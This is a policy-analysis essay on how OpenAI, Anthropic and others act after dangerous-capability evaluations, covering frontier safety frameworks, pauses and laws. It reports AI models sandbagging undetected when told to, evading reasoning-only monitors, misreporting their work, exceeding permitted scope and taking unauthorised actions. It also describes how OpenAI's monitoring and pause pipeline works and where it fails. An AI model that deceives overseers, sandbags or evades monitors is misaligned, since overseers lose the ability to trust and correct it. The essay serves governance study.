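The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied in August and September was almost word for word the one it had published in April 2025. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI could have stressed those failures to justify the lower rating of High.

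The condition for lifting the halt is harder to assess, because OpenAI had not specified it. The company had expected to add the missing requirements before any model became Critical, but it wrote them only during August, when Astra was already waiting. It restarted the large run only after putting them in place, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that however long the work took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

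Read literally, though, the framework called for a halt to all further development until the Critical standard existed. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued other training and testing of Astra. If the standard was complete on 7 August, OpenAI complied fully. But the 18 August post describes the company defining stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests that the standard was not complete by then. In that case, OpenAI took only partial action for up to three weeks.

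The Critical standard showed both signs of evasion described earlier, because OpenAI wrote it after the test result and it allowed the release of the model that had produced that result. But OpenAI had no earlier Critical standard to loosen, and the new requirements were stricter than the ones they replaced. Outsiders cannot tell whether they were as strict as those the company would have written in 2025, when no launch depended on them. Blajev and Curtis want pilots to agree on landing limits before descending for much the same reason.

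On the published evidence, the first reading is right about the large training run, and the second is too strong if it means that OpenAI moved the threshold. The weakness is that OpenAI chose its condition for resuming after the alarm, then decided for itself that the condition was met.

The bigger change to the text had come in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the requirement for a score of "medium" or below. This did not obviously make Astra easier to release, because Astra might have met the old requirement too. OpenAI would have scored it by the flawed method described earlier, rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4 percent of requests to create a demonstration attack, so it would probably have scored low.

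### The framework that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

OpenAI had not published the new version when it released Astra on 3 September. In the release documents, it judged the model by the existing thresholds. It appears not to have published a new version by early December either. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework for its new training requirements, and in November it described its latest safeguards in a blog post.

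In May, before the alarm, OpenAI published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. This policy is not the missing update. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it planned to keep using both documents.

If OpenAI had published the August requirements as its Critical standard, anyone could compare them with what the company requires for the next Critical model. At present, readers have to assemble them from several posts and a system card, and OpenAI can change them without amending its main policy.

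### How strong the evidence for the safeguards was

After OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the release depended on the second verdict, whether its safeguards were sufficient. Some of the evidence was favorable. In tests using known tricks for getting past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures are for the model alone, without the filters that also check requests and answers. Four private firms tried to break the full set of protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. However, OpenAI's own searches found new methods that got Astra to help write attacks, and the company added protections in response.

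Restricting access was a large part of the case. Customers approved for a programme called Daybreak Blue get a version that completes 92 percent of requests for a demonstration attack, which security teams use to check whether a flaw is real. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). In the terms used for Heron, OpenAI accepted part of the loss from withholding a useful model to lower the risk of releasing a dangerous one.

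Evidence about Astra's own behaviour was weaker. In tests with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, cautioning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that models may recognise when they are being tested.

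OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, could make a model that crosses a threshold appear to fall short of it. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases on one test and none on another. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it tends to sandbag. But its ability to do so undetected weakens any verdict of "threshold not crossed", including OpenAI's finding that Astra fell short of Critical in biology.

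Outside evaluators had little time. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra but could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. It found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring and reached no conclusion about whether monitoring would work overall.

OpenAI sent its internal report on the safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation. Leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind such assessments, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained.

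OpenAI published much more than an announcement that Astra was safe. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so even a reader who accepts every test result cannot check whether Astra met the requirement.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's August changes include a rule with a much clearer default. It applies to the monitoring of models at work, such as Astra using software tools during training. According to OpenAI's post of 18 August, the process has four steps:

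1. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity.
3. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
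4. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two half-hours are separate, so a model could keep working for about an hour after its activity first looked suspicious, even if everyone met the targets.

This is a presumptive rule with a deadline. Anyone who wants the work to continue has to show that the alert is false, and the work pauses if they don't do so in time. An OpenAI team therefore cannot keep a training run going by investigating slowly, whereas the chief executive in the Heron example could keep a model in use by ordering five more weeks of tests.

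The standard of proof is high enough that staff who are 95 percent sure an alert is false should still pause, because they have not shown it conclusively. By the earlier threshold formula, pausing is right if letting a real breach continue is more than 19 times as bad as a needless pause. It probably is, because staff can restart a training run within hours or days but may never recover a stolen model. The same standard would be harder to justify for halting a product launch, which has larger and longer-lasting consequences.

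日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that it automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For that one event, OpenAI has replaced a presumptive rule with a mandatory one that needs no human decision.

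The rule can work only if the monitors detect the problem. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and then checked whether monitors caught the successful attacks. A monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions caught all of them. A monitor limited to the reasoning caught far fewer when Astra had information about that monitor, even though nobody had told the model to hide anything. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

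OpenAI's August post gave no count of alerts, pauses or missed deadlines, so outsiders cannot calculate how often OpenAI followed its rules. The company could publish those figures without revealing how the monitors work. The figures would also accumulate much faster than figures on launches, because a single training run could produce many alerts.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a halt without a threshold

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,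 said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and how it reported its work to users.

OpenAI's stated reasons for cancelling Astra concerned the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold. Astra wrote better, handled complex tasks on its own and gave up less easily, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 because good results outweighed a concern about behaviour, but it cancelled Astra because the concern about behaviour outweighed these advantages.

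After the GPT-4o mistake, OpenAI changed its launch process to let deception and unreliability block a release, which may have helped. But other things had changed too. Testers had only a vague impression of the GPT-4o update, whereas OpenAI had test results showing what was wrong with GPT-6.1. A model that ignores its limits can do more damage when it acts through other software than when it only talks. OpenAI was also under scrutiny, with a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general under way.

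OpenAI probably also gave up less by withholding GPT-6.1 than it would have by withholding the first Astra, because its customers already had a recent and very capable model and it hoped to reuse the underlying model in later versions. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch even when no published trigger requires it, but not that it would give up a model with no close substitute.

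It also doesn't show that written triggers are unnecessary. OpenAI did not have to say in advance how much deception was too much, so it could have released the same model and called the results acceptable. Outsiders would then have had no verdict to compare with the decision. They learn about a discretionary halt when a company chooses to announce it, and they may never learn that a launch was nearly halted.

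### Safety cases

On the day it announced the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI also proposed a different kind of default. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and how to investigate incidents of model misbehavior.

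Under the Preparedness Framework, work continues until a test gives a reason to stop it. If OpenAI required a safety case, work would stop unless someone gave a good enough reason to continue. A danger that testing missed would then be less likely to get through, because a test that found nothing would not be enough without an argument that it could have found the problem. For Astra, that argument would have to address the evidence that the model can sandbag without detection.

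OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. By 18 November, it had added them to its process. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

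Changing the default leaves open who judges the safety case. A safety case can be long and careful and still reach the conclusion its readers want, especially if its writers work for the people planning the launch. The August requirements had the same problem. OpenAI could address it in the framework it has yet to publish by naming someone outside the company's leadership who can reject a case.

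## Case report: Anthropic's commitment to pause and what replaced it

OpenAI wrote its requirements for Critical models only when it had a model that needed them. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, before reaching the levels at which a pause would have cost it the most. Nine months later, Anthropic announced a pause, although no rule required it to.

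### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level pairs a set of model abilities with the protections they require. These protections include containment measures, which guard against a model's theft or escape and so apply from training onwards, and deployment measures, which guard against misuse by customers or staff.

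| Level | The model's abilities | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act on its own | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, safeguards that pass attacks by experts |
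| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

A catastrophe here means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

In the policy's central sentence, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the level concerned. Scaling means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The rule compares a verdict on capability with a verdict on safeguards. If Heron reached ASL-3 while its security met only ASL-2, its training would have to stop until its security met ASL-3.

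That sentence has no exceptions, so the rule as worded was mandatory, although Anthropic could revise the policy through a formal process. According to a footnote, another company having a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

Under an exception in Version 2, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception made the rule presumptive, much as OpenAI's clause about rivals did for OpenAI's framework.

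### The third level and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. It did so because it could no longer make a good case that there was little risk of Opus 4 helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could provide such help.

Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so the results no longer gave much reassurance. But passing them was not strong evidence of danger either, because making a real weapon takes much more than answering questions. Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

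Anthropic therefore treated an inconclusive verdict as if the threshold had been crossed, as OpenAI did with Astra a year later. Nobody knows whether the alarm was correct, and if the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic would still have been waiting for that proof in February 2026.

The required action was affordable. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections, without pausing anything. It described the burden as "reasonable costs" to its operations but gave no figure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work involved. The main protection was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, judged requests for exemptions, and made sure that partner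 companies selling the models ran the same checks.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised on this work at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. This is an insider's judgement with no comparison group, but it is some evidence that the rule changed what Anthropic did. The safeguards were still incomplete, since the biological-safety filters missed some contractors' traffic from that same month until April 2026.

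### Requirements that changed first

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, it amended a footnote about whom ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, meaning that the security did not have to stop them. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled engineer who decides to copy the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

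According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about this standard. Some thought it required protection against even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without one of its main new security measures. On the stricter reading, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its rule.

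The amendment may show both signs of evasion described earlier. It may well have allowed the release, and it probably came after testers had reported that they could not rule out the danger, although Anthropic's version history doesn't record when they reported this. In Anthropic's favour, it published the change, and few organisations can reliably stop a skilled insider. Even so, Anthropic appears to have adjusted the requirement to what it could achieve by the launch date.

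Anthropic also missed a second commitment, made in its 2023 announcement, to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1 added some capability thresholds above ASL-3 in March 2025, but in February 2026 the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

Smaller lapses had led to looser rules before. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, promised to track compliance better, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The extra time may have produced better tests, but the looser rule will improve compliance figures even if nobody works faster, as with the proposed landing gates.

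### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It no longer promised to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate. Semafor described the change as the end of a binary trigger. Three things took its place:

- **Frontier Safety Roadmap:** public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress.
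- **Risk Reports:** an account, every three to six months, of what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains.
- **Recommendations for the industry:** the protections that Anthropic believes would manage the risks if every developer adopted them. It does not promise to meet them alone.

Anthropic must still publish the roadmap and the reports, and it must get outside reviews of the reports once its models become very capable. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its rivals' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties are mandatory, but Anthropic can fulfil all of them and still release the model. Karnofsky acknowledges that the text doesn't require the roadmap or the reports to be good.

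Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
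| 3.4 | 8 July | Kept the same main sections as 3.0 |

Freedom to pause is not a duty to pause, and Anthropic noted that version 3.0 had already allowed it.

By April the company had met two of its first roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data. A company can meet goals like these just by assigning people to them. A harder goal is to develop a way of attacking the company's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

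### Anthropic's reasons

One of Anthropic's reasons for replacing the commitment was that test results were ambiguous. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be too weak a message to persuade them.

But ambiguity had not stopped Anthropic from acting on its own in May 2025. At higher levels, the losses from acting would be larger. With the values used for Heron (L = 8 and C = 1), withholding a model is right when the chance of danger is above 11 percent. If the action is a pause lasting years and C rises to 8, the chance has to be above 50 percent, and a company that can't rule out the danger may still think it much less likely than that. If more capable models could also do eight times as much harm, the threshold falls back to 11 percent. Ambiguity is therefore a good reason to drop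 the promise only if the losses from a long pause would be very large compared with the harm it would prevent.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would prevent little harm. In the introduction to version 3.0, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it warns that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic also feared losing its ability to do safety research.

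This argument is strong when a less careful rival is level with Anthropic or ahead of it, but weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because then Anthropic's own model would introduce the danger. Version 2 already made an exception for when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, so the argument supports keeping that exception more clearly than it supports removing the rule.

The company also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. The US government was also showing little interest in regulation that would have bound everyone.

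### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3.0. He thinks the old rule had begun to make Anthropic less safe, and he doesn't present the change as a regrettable necessity.

His argument starts from the goals he had for such policies, which were to make companies hurry to build protections, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first article on the subject even suggested an escape clause for a developer whose rivals kept going, provided it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

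A deadline makes people hurry only if they think they can meet it. The protection against misuse that ASL-3 required was difficult but achievable, and teams across the company worked on it. ASL-4 seemed to require security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need this security within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have it ready in time without a pause of perhaps several years or something equally drastic. The urgency therefore disappeared, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that their models wouldn't reach the threshold soon.

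The old rule also gave the people who assessed the risk an incentive to soften their verdicts, since declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered requirements that nobody knew how to meet. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the change.

A decision made two weeks before version 3.0 shows how much room there was for such pressure to affect a verdict. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It then voluntarily published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. The conclusion may have been correct, but outsiders could not have distinguished it from one softened under pressure.

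This is the best argument for the change, but the problem it raises has another remedy. In the earlier model of evaluators, full enforcement worked best once the evaluator was more independent. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let someone else decide the verdict. Instead it removed the consequence, which makes it easier to give an honest verdict but leaves that verdict less useful.

The first months under the new policy fit Karnofsky's prediction of franker reports. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, which would have been hard to leave out under any policy. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, but it had no plan to release a model that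 appeared stronger than any it sold.

Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alert the world. He expects that a pause made while the evidence is ambiguous would look like a false alarm and help rivals raise money and recruit. A company is more credible in proposing that everyone slow down when it is near the front of the race. The quick endorsements of Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown give Karnofsky's view some support, since Anthropic was then among the leaders.

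He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can define them in advance, because they depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing. A promise tied to rivals' behaviour would have a similar problem, because Anthropic can't easily find out how well those companies protect their models.

That objection doesn't apply to a pledge to pause if named rivals publicly sign the same pledge, because Anthropic could tell whether they had signed without inspecting anyone's safeguards. If Karnofsky is right that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, those rivals would not sign, and Anthropic would be free to continue.

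Without such a pledge, the company's leaders have to decide whether to pause at the time when the pressure to continue is greatest, which is the problem of time inconsistency. In the earlier model, giving a decision maker discretion works well if their bias is small. Karnofsky thinks well of Anthropic's people and says openly that these policies depend on staff who take them seriously. Commenters on his post pointed out that he and Amodei both stand to gain financially from Anthropic's success. That is a reason not to assume without evidence that their bias is small, though it doesn't refute his arguments.

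### People who had relied on the promise

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects instead that people acted on the promise to pause, so Anthropic owes something for breaking it even if breaking it was right. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. He thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the rule, which he thinks showed more integrity than quietly rewriting the policy just before a launch.

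Anthropic's own words support him. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The first sentence of version 2.2 of the policy describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That version was in force until the day Anthropic removed the commitment.

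There is less evidence about what people did in response. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. He had already accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment.

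His other defence is that the policy was always open to revision but hard to revise. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year. A slow process gives outsiders some protection, because a company can't abandon the rule in the week of a launch. But Anthropic changed the footnote on insiders days before a launch, so not every part of the policy had that protection. Mowshowitz also disputes that dropping the commitment was a natural step for a living document. People who expected adjustments to the safeguards had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop the rule that made them compulsory.

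He argues further that the broken promise will make later agreements harder, both among developers and with governments. The two-developer game shows how this could happen. In the version with a small penalty for continuing, a developer gets 3 by pausing and 2.8 by continuing if its rival pauses, and 0 or 0.3 if the rival continues. If p is the chance that the rival keeps a promise to pause, pausing is better when

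3p > 2.8p + 0.3(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 60 percent. A developer that trusts its rival's promise at 70 percent will pause, and one that trusts it at 50 percent will not. A modest loss of trust could therefore end an agreement that both sides wanted.

It is unknown whether Anthropic's decision has had this effect. Other companies have not stopped responding to Anthropic, since OpenAI matched its promise to give outside evaluators permanent access. But in December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

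### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
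|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, moved from November | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training |

The condition for ending the release pause comes from a hostile article, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives a matching reason for the pause, that the safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Neither article mentions a score the classifiers must reach.

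The pause covers only the general release of new models. Existing models stay on sale, including two that Anthropic had launched on 9 November, and the company could still offer a new model to selected customers. Staff can use a new model for safety work immediately and for other research after two weeks.

No stated trigger required any of this, and Version 3 has no rule that would halt a release. The training delay did not follow an incident either, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Yet the release pause closely follows the logic of the 2023 commitment, because Anthropic judged that its models had advanced faster than its safeguards and withheld them. Amodei also wants a law to block training or deployment when a model passes certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would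 restore the main idea of the old rule and apply it to rivals too, which is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the rule.

Critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint. Before the essay appeared, the company's share prospectus had disclosed in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. But outsiders can't see the original schedule, so they can't tell whether training would have started on time without the security work.

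It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half the lead of a company three months ahead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" to launches. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price has many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the news as a disaster.

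### A pause without a rule

Anthropic also held back at other times in 2026 without a rule that forced it to. In April it kept its Mythos Preview model from the general public over cybersecurity concerns, as Quartz (2026) reported. It later paused some training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, so it could add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which it tests them. Teams moved to security work had to meet set criteria before they could finish, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

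These decisions count against the prediction that a company freed from its promise would never slow down, and they support Karnofsky's claim that flexible policies leave room for good decisions. But they aren't enough to calculate an adherence rate, because Anthropic hasn't listed the times its staff raised similar concerns and it went ahead. They also don't show that the old rule was unnecessary, because the protections Anthropic now wants to improve include the classifiers, which researchers had prioritised largely because of that rule.

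The old promise would have mattered most in the case Karnofsky feared, a pause of several years while rivals continued. Anthropic's pause in November doesn't show whether the company would accept a two-year pause, because a company willing to pause for only six weeks would have acted the same way.

For the longer case, only a sentence in Amodei's essay remains. He believes that AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. An outside evaluator could in principle have checked the 2023 trigger, which was a gap between a model's abilities and its safeguards, but nobody outside the company can check what its leaders believe.

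In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin. If it publishes its standard for "good enough" before deciding, others can check the decision against it. A standard published afterwards would have the same weakness as the one OpenAI wrote for Astra.

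## Comparison of texts: what public commitments and AI laws require after an adverse evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the rule they were following, judged whether they had met it and could change it. A joint commitment with other companies, or a law, could remove some of those powers. The comparison below covers five such texts and answers six questions about each: what the trigger is, who declares that it has been met, what action must follow, who may make an exception, who learns of it and what the penalty is. The answers show only what the texts require, so they can't be used to calculate how often companies comply.

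### The five texts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary promises, which the AGORA policy database reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and name the thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

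Google DeepMind's own policy, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level when it helps attackers enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

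The last two texts are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | Seoul commitments | Google's framework | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Risk above the company's own "intolerable" threshold, despite safeguards | A Critical Capability Level, or an earlier alert threshold | Risk that is unacceptable by the company's own criteria | Whatever the company's published framework names | As in California |
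| **Who declares it** | The company | The company, with outside experts as needed | The company, normally with outside evaluators | The company | The company |
| **Action** | No development or deployment | Safeguards, then a review before release | No further development, sale or use until the risk is acceptable | Whatever the framework promises | As in California |
| **Who may make an exception** | Nobody named | An unnamed "governance function" | Nobody, but the company writes the criteria | The company, by changing its framework and publishing its reasons | As in California |
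| **Who learns of it** | The public, in general terms | Governments, in some cases | The EU's AI Office | The public sees the framework, and the state gets incident reports | As in California, with a new state office |
| **Penalty** | None | None of its own | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

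### Strict words and loose ones

The Seoul commitments have the strictest wording but the weakest enforcement. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. This rule is mandatory, but each company sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for breaking its promise.

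Some signatories may not have set any thresholds, in which case no test result could cross one. The original sixteen had agreed to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025, but only ten of them are among the twelve companies whose safety policies METR counted later that year. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. They may have written something that METR would not count as a safety policy.

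Google's framework describes the steps in more detail and leaves more room for judgement. Its first trigger is an alert threshold, set low enough to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually to add safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

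In Heron's case, such a policy would let the company respond to a score of 64 by raising the alert threshold from 60 to 75. This would show both signs of evasion described earlier, but the policy provides for the change in advance and limits it to models that the company judges to be far from the real danger.

Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google may release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has reviewed a safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable. The default is therefore no release, which makes the rule presumptive. Google's framework doesn't identify who can override this default, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" but the new version an improvement overall.

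Three other passages loosen the rule:

- Safeguards against misuse are a condition only for external release, so Google can continue to train the model and use it internally without them.
- Google recommends a level of security for each threshold, but it can accept less if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models. If two companies both relied on that comparison, neither would have to improve. OpenAI's clause about rivals at least requires its safeguards to stay ahead of theirs.
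- Google may decide on the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Google also promises less disclosure than the other texts require. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to public safety, the company will "aim to share" relevant information with governments. It does not have to report a model whose safeguards it considers sufficient.

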